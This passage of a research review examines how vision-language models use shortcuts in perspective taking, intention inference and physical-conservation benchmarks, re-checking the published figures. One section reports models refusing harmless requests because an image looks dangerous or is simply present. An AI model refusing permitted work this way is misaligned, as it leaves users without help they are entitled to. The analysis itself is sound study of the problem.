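GPT-4o-mini's scores fit a model that reports the camera's view. The reasoning model o4-mini does best when the views are nearly opposite and worst at intermediate angles. Prunty and colleagues suspect that it uses a mirroring rule, swapping left and right or inverting the symbol, and fails at angles where no such rule works. A model that uses this kind of rule could do well on FlipSet without being able to take perspectives in general.

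Newer models show a similar dip on a different task. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tests how well they handle changes in the viewpoint on a scene. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100% when the viewpoint stayed the same, 10% after a change of 135 degrees, and 45% after a change of 180 degrees. At the same angles, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65%, 15% and 45%, and the one person who took the test scored 100%, 85% and 75%. These percentages appear to come from 20 trials per angle, so they are rough, but scores pooled over all the models were also lowest at 135 degrees.

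### Perspective tokens

If a model errs because it doesn't use the direction a person is facing, making it state that direction before it answers may help. Leonard and Murray did this with LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (January 2026). They added "perspective tokens", which work like new words for positions and directions, to the model's vocabulary and fine-tuned it to produce them from the picture.

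The first kind, embodiment tokens, describes a person's body. The model gives the image coordinates of the shoulders and hips and then one of eight direction tokens. During training, the correct direction token comes from the positions of the two shoulders:

θ = atan2(−(y_R − y_L), x_R − x_L)

Here x and y are the coordinates of the right (R) and left (L) shoulders, with y increasing down the picture. Each token covers 45 degrees of θ. If a man has his back to the camera, his right shoulder is on the right of the picture and θ is near 0. If he faces the camera, his right shoulder is on the left and θ is near 180 degrees.

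This angle is cruder than the eight directions suggest, because it measures the slope of the line between the shoulders in the picture. When a man standing upright turns from a back view to a side view, his shoulders draw closer together but stay roughly level, so θ stays near 0 until they cross over and then jumps to 180. The token therefore mostly records whether he faces towards the camera or away from it, which is the information needed for a rule that swaps left and right.

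Rotation tokens are more general. They give the positions of the reference (the person or thing whose view matters) and the object in question, and the direction each faces, in steps of 36 degrees. A separate program that estimates orientation produces the training labels, which also work for animals and chairs.

Leonard and Murray then asked the model whether objects were to the left or right from the reference's point of view. The table gives its accuracy when the reference faces roughly the same way as the camera (aligned) and roughly the opposite way (opposed), averaged over prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. As a control, they trained versions of the model that express the same information in ordinary words.

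| | Rendered scenes, aligned | Rendered scenes, opposed | Photographs, aligned | Photographs, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| Embodiment tokens | 95% | 95% | 58% | 86% |
| Same information in words | 80% | 85% | 71% | 89% |
| Rotation tokens | 100% | 80% | 65% | 91% |
| Same information in words | 95% | 80% | 75% | 87% |

The original model clearly shows the shortcut. In rendered scenes, it gets every answer right when the views agree and none right when they are opposed. Both kinds of token largely remove that gap. (The researchers write that rotation tokens add 30 points at opposed angles, but their table shows a rise from 0% to 80%.) When reasoning step by step, the model with rotation tokens got only one rendered scene wrong, at 120 degrees, which is fairly close to the angle at which left and right switch.

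The tests are small. The scores for rendered scenes fit ten pictures of each kind, and there are fewer than 50 photographs.

In the photographs, accuracy at opposed angles rose sharply, but accuracy at aligned angles fell from 83% to 58% with embodiment tokens and from about 80% to 65% with rotation tokens. Guessing between left and right gives 50%, so the model with embodiment tokens lost most of its advantage over chance on these easy cases. It seems to have learned to swap left and right too readily. This drop is hard to see in the overall score because about three-quarters of the photographs show opposed views. If both kinds of view counted equally, embodiment tokens would still raise the score substantially, from about 49% for the original model to 72%.

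Leonard and Murray conclude that dedicated tokens are necessary to overcome the egocentric bias fully. Results on the rendered scenes partly support this for embodiment tokens, but at opposed angles the version of rotation tokens written in words did as well as the tokens themselves. In photographs, both versions in words did slightly better than the tokens when aligned and opposed views are weighted equally. On 3DSRBench, a set of spatial questions about everyday photographs that includes animals and furniture, the original model scored 40%, embodiment tokens 54% and rotation tokens 62%. The versions in words scored 63% and 62%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the model to work out the facing direction, whether it writes that direction in tokens or in words.

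The image encoder stayed frozen here too, so it must already have supplied usable information about facing direction. Leonard and Murray also found units inside the original model whose activity varied smoothly with the angle of the reference, though this doesn't show that the model used them in its answers.

### Drawing the other viewpoint

Current models do much worse from other viewpoints than from the camera's. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 81% of questions from the camera's viewpoint and 56% of those from the viewpoint of someone or something in the picture. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84% and 48%. The two sets contain different questions, so viewpoint may not account for the whole gap.

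Xiao and colleagues' method trains a model to mark which way is front, left and up for the other observer. A simple program draws these directions on the picture as arrows, and the model answers from the annotated version. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised accuracy from 47% to 54% for viewpoints in the picture and from 45% to 56% for imagined observers. When they turned the arrows by 90 degrees, accuracy for imagined observers fell by 8 points, so the model uses the arrows.

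As with perspective tokens, the gain came with a drop in accuracy on questions from the camera's own viewpoint, from 80% to 74%. Unnecessary arrows can't explain much of that drop, because the model requested them on only 3% of those questions. The training must have changed how the model answers even from the original picture.

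## Inferring what an agent intends or a user means

VLMs that can't work out what another person sees may still do well when asked what that person is trying to do. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models on both kinds of question and found that they did much better on intentions. Since an intention is as hidden as a viewpoint, this would be an exception to the pattern in the earlier cases, but only if the models could not have found the answers from something easier, such as a familiar scene or the wording of the question.

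### IntentBench and PerspectBench

Gao and colleagues used two benchmarks. IntentBench has 100 items, each with one picture of an ambiguous social situation or a cartoon of the kind developmental psychologists use. PerspectBench has 241 items based on the three-mountain task, in which a child picks the photograph that shows a model landscape as another person sees it. PerspectBench uses three or four cans instead of the mountains, and a doll facing them from some angle instead of the other person.

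Every model scored above chance (about 25%) on IntentBench, and the best ones, such as GPT-4o, came close to human accuracy. On PerspectBench, every model scored below chance (about 29%). Accuracy rose with model size on IntentBench, where the fitted line starts at 39%, but barely changed with size on PerspectBench, where the line starts at 14%.

The researchers explain the gap by proposing that general knowledge of how people behave is enough to infer an intention, while taking a perspective requires an internal model of the scene that can be rotated. More simply, the models may rely on a proxy that gives the right answer on one test and the wrong answer on the other. Scores far below chance on PerspectBench suggest that the models chose the camera's view and that this was usually wrong. On IntentBench, the most obvious reading of the scene may usually be right.

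Suppose a picture shows a woman holding a watering can next to a drooping plant. A model can answer "to water the plant" because watering cans and plants often appear together, without considering anything about her. In an incongruent version, the pot would already be overflowing and she would be carrying the can away from it. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern, noting that pictures like those in IntentBench may be common in training data. They add that people may also infer intentions from learned associations between surroundings and actions. Some of their ambiguous scenes may work against such associations, but they did not score those scenes separately.

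The human baseline came from 22 students, and the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of them got right, so the human score is high by design. The researchers also found almost no correlation (0.03) between models' scores on the two tests and concluded that the abilities are largely independent. But if nearly all the models were reporting the camera's view, their PerspectBench scores barely measure how well each could take a perspective, and the low correlation is weak evidence that the abilities are independent.

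### IntentQA and the same action in different scenes

A better test would show the same action in scenes where it has different purposes. *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a video benchmark with 16,297 questions about 4,303 everyday videos and five answer options per question. The paper's example is a person pointing at a cup. At a dining table, the person may want water, but in front of a sink full of dirty cups, they may want someone to wash up. A model that always links pointing with the same purpose will get some of these questions wrong.

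This controls for the shortcut of guessing the intention from the action, but the wording can still reveal the answer because each video has its own question and options. The table shows how much the words alone help in answering.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| InstructGPT, text only | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, text only | 54.6% |
| Basic video model | 51.4% |
| Full system with GPT-4 and video | 64.8% |
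| Humans | 78.5% |

Without seeing any video, GPT-4 scored higher than the basic video model. In one example, the question is why a child put a spoon in his mouth, and common sense is enough to choose "eat". In another, a girl cries after taking off a sock. The text-only model guessed that she did not want to give something away, but the video shows that she had knocked her foot on the floor.

The same examples suggest that some models rely on a visual proxy. For the child with the spoon, two of the simpler video models chose "scoop food", the most obvious action on the screen. For the crying girl, they chose "ready to dance", apparently because of how she was moving. These are single cases picked for illustration, so they don't show how often models mistake a conspicuous movement for a purpose.

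Li, Wei and colleagues also built contrast sets, which are altered versions of the test meant to expose superficial pattern matching. They replaced one wrong option with a near copy of the right one, for example "perch keyboard on his lap" next to "put keyboard on his lap", and measured robustness as the relative drop in accuracy. With very similar verbs, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 59.7% for their full system (a relative drop of 8%), from 78.5% to 76.2% for people (3%), and from 54.6% to 54.0% for text-only GPT-4 (1%).

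By this measure, a model that never saw the videos is more robust than people. The contrast sets change the answer options but not the video, so they test how carefully a model reads the options. When the replacement option had the wrong gender, text-only GPT-4 improved to 57.1%, probably because many questions mention the person's gender. A test of whether models use the scene would keep the question and all five options but swap the video for one in which a different option is right.

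Newer models score much higher on the original test. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on IntentQA's training questions and reached about 85%, above the human score. They did not train a comparison model on the text alone, so it is unknown how much the video contributed. They also asked models to answer in their own words, and the answers shared few words with the reference answers. They argue that a list of options narrows the task and lets a model use "structural shortcuts". That is plausible given the text-only scores, but counting shared words also penalises correct answers that are phrased differently, so it is hard to judge how much performance fell.

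### Relay Chain

In everyday videos, it is difficult to separate a person's purpose from everything that usually goes with it. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) uses an artificial world where the two can be separated. Its benchmark, Relay Chain, is set on an 11-by-11 grid with two gates. Two operators each hold a lever that keeps one gate open, and a traveller has to pass through both gates to reach a goal. Each of the three can see only the cells within a distance of five.

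When the operator's lever is close to the gate, the operator sees the traveller go through and can let go. If the lever is far away, the traveller crosses out of sight, and the operator should keep holding it because, as far as the operator knows, the traveller may still need the gate. The researchers call the near layout "true belief" and the far one "false belief", and nothing else differs between them. They also made counter-scenarios in which the traveller stops three cells before the gate and never crosses. An operator who can't see the gate in these scenarios isn't mistaken about anything, so "false belief" only means that the gate is out of view.

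The model receives four to eight frames of an episode and a yes-or-no question. Each of the 444 scenarios appears in both layouts. The first three rows of this table show the right answers for an operator, and the last two show the answers that two simple rules would produce.

| | Crosses, in view | Crosses, out of view | Never crosses, in view | Never crosses, out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
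| Belief: does the operator see the traveller cross? | yes | no | no | no |
| Knowledge: can the operator tell whether the traveller crossed? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Intent: should the operator release the lever? | yes | no | no | no |
| Rule: "yes" if the traveller crossed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rule: always "no" | no | no | no | no |

"Intent" is used unusually here to mean the action the operator should take given what they have seen, rather than the purpose behind an action the model has watched.

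On the belief question about the first operator, Qwen2-VL and Gemma 4 scored 100% in three of the four conditions and 0% when the traveller crossed out of view. InternVL2.5 scored similarly, with 84%, 0%, 95% and 100%. These models answered according to whether the traveller crossed, using that as a proxy for whether the operator saw it. Without the counter-scenarios, a model that always answers "yes" could have produced the same scores.

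Majumdar and colleagues overstate their results when they write that all four models show this pattern. LLaVA-NeXT-Video was right in only about half of the cases where the traveller never crossed, so it wasn't reliably following the event. With the second operator, Qwen2-VL and Gemma 4 also got about half of the out-of-view crossings right.

The models did take visibility into account when asked what the operator knew. When the traveller crossed, Qwen2-VL and Gemma 4 were always right about whether the first operator could tell that this had happened, and InternVL2.5 was nearly always right. But when the operator had a clear view of a gate that nobody crossed, Qwen2-VL scored 48%, Gemma 4 59% and InternVL2.5 0%. InternVL2.5 seems to treat an operator as knowing something only when there was an event to see.

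### A proxy and a fixed default

On the intent question, all four models answered not to release the lever for both operators in every condition. For the first operator, this answer is right in 188 of 288 cases (65%), because releasing is correct only when the traveller crosses in view.

The cautious default of always holding gives the right answer in every counter-scenario, and the models scored 100% on them. This contradicts the claim by Majumdar and colleagues that the counter-scenarios make the default fail. The default fails on the ordinary episodes in which the operator watches the traveller go through. The counter-scenarios are useful for the belief question, where they distinguish models that follow the event from models that always answer "yes".

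A model that answers the belief question from the crossing is using something it sees, so its answer changes when the episode changes. But a model that never recommends releasing the lever isn't using any visual cue for that decision. Its default may come from the wording of the question or from a general preference for the cautious option. Training on pictures that separate what is at the crossing from what the operator can see might correct the first error, but the second would also require training that rewards the model for recommending release at the right time.

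When the models advised the traveller, who has to decide whether to go on towards a gate, their recommendations depended on what had happened in the world, the same kind of proxy as in their belief answers. Gemma 4 recommended going on whenever the gate had opened and waiting whenever it had stayed shut, regardless of whether the traveller could see it. InternVL2.5 recommended going on in about three-quarters of the open-gate cases, with almost no difference between the two layouts, and hardly ever when the gate was shut. These scores don't fit the researchers' description of the traveller answers as a fixed "go", and only the lever answers show a fixed default.

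### Steering belief and watching the decision

An operator should release the lever if and only if they have seen the crossing, so a model that inferred what the operator saw could use that to decide. Majumdar and colleagues wanted to know whether the models have this information but fail to use it. Their method, the Cross-Axis Routing Diagnostic (CARD), has three steps.

They first showed a model an episode together with a statement that either matched what the agent had seen or contradicted it, and trained linear probes to tell the two cases apart from the activations. Each probe yields a direction in the activations that separates matching from contradicting statements. They then steered the model along this direction, or against it, while it answered a question:

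z → z + α · σ · u, with α = +10 or −10

Here z is the activation of one attention head (one of many units that combine information from different tokens), u is the probe's direction, and σ is how much activations normally vary along that direction. They changed 56 heads at once and compared the answers under the two settings. If the decision depends on information about belief, pushing that information in opposite directions should change the model's recommendation.

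The belief probes were right 78% of the time for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 82% for Qwen2-VL, 93% for InternVL2.5 and 94% for Gemma 4. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The next table shows how often steering along the belief direction changed the answer in 144 scenarios with the first operator.

| | Belief answers | Knowledge answers | Intent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15% | 29% | 0% |
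| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 30% | 5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 41% | 40% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32% | 30% | 6% |

The few intent answers that changed did so in both directions, so accuracy hardly changed. Removing the belief direction from the activations also had almost no effect on the decision. The researchers conclude that the models encode what an agent believes and use it to answer questions about belief and knowledge, but not to decide what to do. They call this a routing failure.

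The experiment supports this less firmly than the table suggests, because steering along the *intent* direction didn't change any intent answers for the first operator either. That direction was taken from statements about the right action, so it should have changed the recommended action most easily. The default answer may be too firmly fixed for steering to change, in which case the result is little evidence about belief in particular. Majumdar and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that the intent answers were mixed before steering, but every answer for the first operator was to keep holding. The traveller is a better test because those answers did vary, and steering along the belief direction there raised average accuracy by at most 4 points.

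The probes may also have partly detected the statements themselves instead of an estimate the model had formed from the frames. In one control, the researchers removed every difference between the two cases except the wording of the statements, and accuracy changed by no more than two points. For Qwen2-VL, the best single probe was already 100% accurate after the first quarter of an episode, probably before the traveller had reached a gate. Both results are consistent with this explanation.

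The fixed default is well supported. The researchers tried 12 versions of the prompt, including one that stated the rule outright (release only if the operator can see that the traveller has finished crossing). In their detailed results, 5 of 192 combinations of prompt, model and role passed their threshold of more than 50% accuracy in both layouts, and they don't regard any of these as a real recovery. In the Director Task, by contrast, first asking what the director could see helped several recent commercial models choose the right block.

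The four main models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they were asked about a grid of coloured cells. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave the same fixed answer for the first operator, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models. Majumdar and colleagues make no claim about much larger models or real video. Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone could ask a commercial model the same questions.

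### When the picture decides whether a request is harmful

A system that screens requests has to judge whether helping would cause harm, which can depend on both the user's purpose and the image. For example, helping someone serve the dish in a photograph is harmless if the food is fresh but harmful if it is spoiled, while describing the spoiled dish is harmless. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, asked whether models' activations contain information about both the state of the scene and what the user wants to do.

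They measured this with probes and AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The five existing benchmarks examined were poor tests because the image alone was a strong predictor of the answer. In VLGuard and MMSafeAware, simple colour statistics separated harmful from harmless items with AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. In MSSBench, every image kept the same label whatever the user asked. A probe could therefore do well on these benchmarks by detecting dangerous-looking images.

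To remove this shortcut, the researchers paired each of 198 photographs with one benign and one harmful prompt, so a probe given only the photograph must score exactly 0.5. But a probe given the prompt and a plain grey canvas instead of the photograph scored 0.96 on Qwen3-VL-8B, slightly higher than the 0.94 of a probe given both the prompt and the photograph. Obvious danger words don't explain the text-only result, because the score was still about 0.97 on the 133 pairs that contained none of the words on a list of 80.

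Success on such pairs can't show that a model uses the photograph. Both items in a pair have the same photograph but different prompts, so only the prompt can explain why one is harmful and the other is not. In the notation used earlier for shortcuts, the photograph I adds no information about the label Y once the prompt U is known, or I(Y; I | U) = 0.

### Crossing scenes with requests

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues therefore built groups of four items from MSSBench's images and requests. Each group crosses a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe:

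| | "How do I serve this?" | "What does this look like?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | harmless | harmless |
| Spoiled food | harmful | harmless |

The probe has to give the harmful item the highest score in its group. A rule based on the text gives both serving requests the same score, and a rule based on the picture gives both requests about spoiled food the same score. Either rule can do no better than choose between the tied requests at random, so it finds the harmful item in at most 50% of groups.

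Ranking within groups matters because an overall AUROC would hide that a rule ignores the picture. A text-only rule scores the harmful item above the two requests to describe and level with the other serving request. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.83, which looks good even though the rule never uses the picture.

Probes on an early layer that received both the picture and the prompt ranked the harmful item first in 95.8% of groups on Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% on the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B. No rule based on the picture or the text alone could produce these scores, so the activations must carry information about both.

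This doesn't show that the models combine the picture and the prompt. The researchers also ran each through the model separately, joined the two sets of activations and trained a probe on them. It reached 93.0% and 85.9%, although the model had never processed the picture and the prompt together. Adding up two separate judgements is enough to pick out the harmful item. If a hazardous scene and a request to act each score one point, the harmful item scores two and the others score one, one and zero. A harder test would include a second request that is harmful only in the otherwise safe scene, because no such sum could rank both harmful items correctly.

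Near the end of the network, just before the model begins to answer, the scores fell to 83.1% and 55.6%, below those of the probe on separately processed inputs. The combination is harder to read where it would be most useful, at least with linear probes. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not examine the models' replies, so their results don't show whether either model would refuse to explain how to serve spoiled food. The requests to describe all came from eight templates, so part of the probes' success may come from detecting that wording.

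The shortcuts in the benchmarks affect safety filters built from probes. A picture-based probe on Qwen3-VL-8B, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless items, caught 88% of harmful items in MSSBench when training pictures could reappear in the test, and 30% when they could not. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67.

### Harmless requests refused because of the picture

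The opposite error is to refuse a harmless request because something in the picture looks dangerous. Suppose a user photographs a Halloween costume with a plastic axe and asks how to wash the fabric. A model that refuses may be using the axe as a proxy for harmful intent. *MOSSBench* (2024) collects similar safe requests, and one of its categories of pictures that provoke refusals is "exaggerated risk".

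More recent results suggest that pictures have this effect less often than one might expect. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten models refused less than 26% of harmless requests accompanied by harmful images. Without an image, refusals stayed below 7%, so harmful images may well cause some unnecessary refusals, but these models usually still answered the request. Harmful wording had a much stronger effect. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests, whichever image came with them.

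The picture matters more when the request contains little information. With a neutral standard prompt, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful images, depending on the model, and from 61% to 100% for images containing harmful text. Many of these refusals may be justified, since the model has only the harmful content to respond to. The results suggest that a clear, harmless request usually outweighs an alarming picture.

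A model may refuse a request because it comes with an image, regardless of what the image shows. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 86% of openly harmful requests without an image and 88% to 99% with one, even when the image was blank. Instructions can also lead to refusals that don't depend on the image's content. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) treats safety refusals of harmless questions as spillover from an instruction about harmful requests. To show that the plastic axe itself causes a refusal, a test would have to use the same request and instructions with three images: the costume with the axe, the same costume with a harmless prop, and a blank image.

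## Physical properties in familiar scenes with reversed answers

Objects also have properties that a picture doesn't show directly. When someone pours juice from a tall glass into a wide one, the level drops, but the amount stays the same unless some juice remains in the tall glass. The amount is the hidden property, and the level is a proxy for it. The scene itself can be another proxy. Usually nothing is lost in pouring, so a viewer who recognises the scene can answer "the same amount" without checking the glasses. To detect this shortcut, a test needs familiar scenes in which the usual answer is wrong.

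### CoreCognition

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs have "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, space and people that humans acquire in early childhood. Its benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities, arranged by their stage in Jean Piaget's theory of child development. Infancy includes permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight. Conservation and perspective taking come later, and understanding intentions (intentionality) comes last.

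The researchers tested 230 models with 11 versions of the prompt. The table shows accuracy on four of the abilities and on the whole benchmark.

| | Permanence | Conservation | Perspective taking | Intentionality | All 12 abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88% | 89% | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| o1 | 57% | 78% | 55% | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 70% | 43% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43% | 82% | 29% | 80% | 68% |
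| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32% | 47% | 35% | 74% | 61% |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 53% | 81% | 83% | 31% | 68% |

Overall, o1 scores 12.1 points below people, GPT-4o 17.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 18.7. The paper's text gives larger gaps of 15.9, 21.6 and 22.5 points. Those gaps match a human score of 90.8% rather than 87.0%, so they may come from an earlier human average.

Most of the models do better on abilities that children acquire late than on those they acquire early. This resembles the earlier IntentBench finding that VLMs judge intentions better than viewpoints. However, the questions are harder than the infant experiments that inspired them. In one kind of permanence question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the model has to say where the ball is. A model can fail by losing track of the cup, even if its answers never suggest that the ball has ceased to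 exist.

QVQ-72B-Preview is one of seven models that show the opposite pattern, out of the 30 with published scores. These seven scored 55% to 83% on perspective taking but only 24% to 35% on intentionality. The other 23 all scored at least 51% on intentionality. Some columns may have been mixed up for one batch of models, since the split is so sharp, but the paper does not discuss this split.

The same question applies to one of the main findings, that perspective taking gets worse as models get larger. Three of the seven unusual models have 72 to 78 billion parameters, and if their scores are right, some of the largest models are among the best at it. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to an egocentric bias that grows with size, but it could also come from better vision. A small model that can't make out the picture guesses and scores at chance, while a larger one that sees the scene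 clearly but reports the camera's view scores below chance, as most models did on FlipSet.

### The bridge and its twin

High accuracy on CoreCognition does not show how a model found its answers, so Li and colleagues developed a method called concept hacking. For each of 45 benchmark items, they made a second version that kept the question and the irrelevant details but reversed the correct answer.

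One item shows a bridge that extends over the ocean and looks narrower in the distance. The bridge has the same width all along, so the right answer is that it does not get narrower. In the twin item, the viewpoint and surroundings are the same, but the bridge does get narrower.

A single picture can contain enough evidence to tell whether a bridge really narrows or only appears to because of distance. If the bridge is straight and level, lines drawn along its edges meet on the horizon when the edges are parallel and below the horizon when the bridge tapers toward its far end. The diagnostic cue is therefore how fast the edges converge, and the proxy is the familiar scene, where narrowing is almost always an effect of distance.

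Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Original | Twin | Label in the paper | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | core knowledge | judging the edges against the rest of the scene |
| right | wrong | shortcut | always answering "same width" |
| wrong | right | core deficit | always answering "narrower", as it looks |
| wrong | wrong | core deficit | misreading both pictures, or guessing |

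In the second row, the model gives the same answer to both pictures although the bridge's shape differs, so its correct answer to the original must come from something the two pictures share. For example, when asked to explain its answer about a tapering bridge, GPT-4o described the narrowing as an illusion, which would have been correct for the original.

The distinction between a shortcut and a deficit is less clear than it appears from the labels. A model that always answers "narrower" also relies on an easily visible proxy, the apparent width, and ignores the diagnostic cue. It fails on the original instead of the twin because the apparent width happens to be misleading in the original.

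### What 45 pairs can support

A single pair is weak evidence about a model, because with two answer options a guesser gets the original right and the twin wrong a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues therefore compared each model's accuracy on all the originals with its accuracy on all the twins. One group of models did well on the originals and scored below chance on the twins, and another group did the reverse. Most models were above chance on both, but almost none did equally well on both, whereas people did.

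With 45 pictures of each kind, a model that guesses between two options will usually score from about 35% to 65%. Only a score outside this range is good evidence of a preference, but among about 200 models, a few will fall outside it by chance. There are also too few pairs to compare the 12 abilities, since an even split would give each one fewer than four.

The altered pictures are unusual, which might explain part of the difference. Real bridges rarely taper over their whole length, and editing can leave marks that confuse a model. But confusion alone would not explain why some models scored below chance on the twins, and the human results show that the twins are solvable. Researchers could measure the effect of unusualness by adding a third picture that is just as strange but leaves the answer unchanged, such as a bridge of constant width with an impossible surface.

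A model could also take the answer from the wording of the question, as it often could on IntentQA. Both pictures in a pair have the same question, so a model that ignores the pictures would also get one right and one wrong.

### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

The CoreCognition paper reports no straightforward relation between a model's size and its susceptibility to concept hacking. Many of the models that relied on shortcuts were small and weak, but large models such as GPT-4o did too, so size does not remove the problem. These results do not show that size makes the problem worse, although the abstract states that models "rely on shortcut learning as they scale" and the paper's last key finding is that growing models show deficits and shortcuts instead of progress.

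A direct test would compare size with the accuracy gap between originals and twins, using far more than 45 pairs. A later benchmark on conservation, by some of the same researchers, comes close.

### Conservation and the answer that is always "same"

Conservation is the understanding that a quantity can stay the same while its appearance changes. Young children often judge number by the length of a row and volume by the height of a liquid. VLMs might do the same, since length and height are easy to see.

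In *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 365 questions. Some questions showed a change in three pictures, for example two equal rows of coins, a hand spreading out one row, and the result. In others, the model saw only a final arrangement and had to compare the quantities. GPT-4o correctly answered 97% of the three-picture questions but only 31% of the single-picture questions, and 22% of the single-picture questions about number.

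The researchers concluded that VLMs know the law of conservation without understanding quantity. The 97% is weak evidence that they know the law, because nothing was added or removed in the questions about a change. A model that always answers "the same" would score 100% on them. No model scored above about 38% overall, so GPT-4o's two scores imply that probably only about 40 of the 365 questions involved a change.

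The errors on number are more informative. GPT-4o got 74 of the 95 questions wrong, and each wrong answer was the opposite of what the length of the rows would suggest. The researchers think it took the more densely packed row to have more coins. If so, it used a different proxy from the one that misleads children. They did not give the questions to people, so it is hard to say whether some pictures were misleading in other ways.

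### ConservationBench

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, added the missing twins. Their ConservationBench has 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same and 192 matched videos in which it changes. It covers four quantities:

- number: someone spreads out a row of coins, and in the twin also adds a coin to it
- length: someone moves one of two equal straws, and in the twin also changes its length (the straws are extendable)
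- volume: someone pours liquid into a glass of another shape, and in the twin leaves some behind
- size: someone reshapes a lump of dough, and in the twin keeps part of it in their hand

The models received between 3 and 16 frames of each video and chose among three answers, such as "the same", "the upper row has more" and "the lower row has more". The table compares the scores of some of the 112 models with those of two simple rules.

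| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Both videos of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 52.1% | 31.2% |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Always "the same" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

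InternVL3.5-1B-MPO, a very small model, beats GPT-5 when the quantity is unchanged. Its results on the twins show that it does so by almost always answering "the same". Across all 112 models, those that did better on the unchanged quantities tended to do worse on the twins (correlation −0.51). This pattern would be expected if the models differed mainly in how often they answered "the same".

The newest models in the table date from 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation than GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8, which researchers have tested on viewpoints.

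### How much the best models use the videos

Random guessing would get both videos of a pair right 1/3 × 1/3 = 11.1% of the time, and 27 models score above that. Luo and colleagues instead give 33.3% as the chance level for pairs, and write that only three models exceed it.

A stricter threshold also covers models that don't guess evenly. Suppose a model can't tell a video from its twin. It then gives "the same" with the same probability s for both. To get the pair right, it must answer "the same" for one video and something else for the other, so its chance of success is at most

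s × (1 − s) ≤ 1/4

Eight models score above 25%, including all the larger ones in the table. They must be detecting the change in at least some of the videos, so "cannot reason" in the paper's title is too strong a claim about these models. They still miss about half or more of the changes, while the six people who took the test missed almost none.

Some of those changes are easy to see. The liquid left behind is still in the first glass, and the coins in the last frame can be counted, since each row starts with three to eight. A model can get these right without imagining the pouring or the spreading. Failure on the twins may therefore reflect trouble counting or comparing pictures, combined with a strong default answer, rather than a specific inability to follow physical changes.

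Most of the VLMs tested also don't make the child's mistake of judging number by length. A model that did would always say that the spread-out row has more coins, so it would score 0% when nothing has been added and 100% on the twins, where that row does have an extra coin. Most models instead score high when nothing has been added and low on the twins. A few small or old models almost never answer "the same", but they get only about half of the twins right, as they would by choosing at random between the other two answers.

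### Where the default comes from

To find out whether the default comes from the pictures or the words, Luo and colleagues tested 62 models with plain white images in place of the frames. The models answered "the same" in 72% to 86% of cases, depending on the group of questions, and in 68% to 74% when given no images. The question alone is evidently enough to produce this answer, perhaps because texts about coins in rows and water in glasses usually explain that the amount stays the same.

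With the real videos, the models were right only about 60% of the time when the quantity was unchanged, less often than with blank frames. The researchers take this to mean that visual content disrupts the default without helping the model to reason, but any imperfect use of the videos will have this effect. The default is always right when the quantity is unchanged, so a model that sometimes departs from it because of what it sees loses points on those questions and can gain points only on the twins.

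Explaining the concept does not help. When 12 models were first given a definition of conservation, they were right on 68% to 86% of the unchanged quantities and 1% to 13% of the twins. This casts doubt on CoreCognition's finding that a short description of the relevant concept raised average accuracy by more than 6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the description helps a model retrieve relevant knowledge. But some descriptions also reveal the usual answer. The one for conservation, for example, mentions properties that stay the same "despite transformations".

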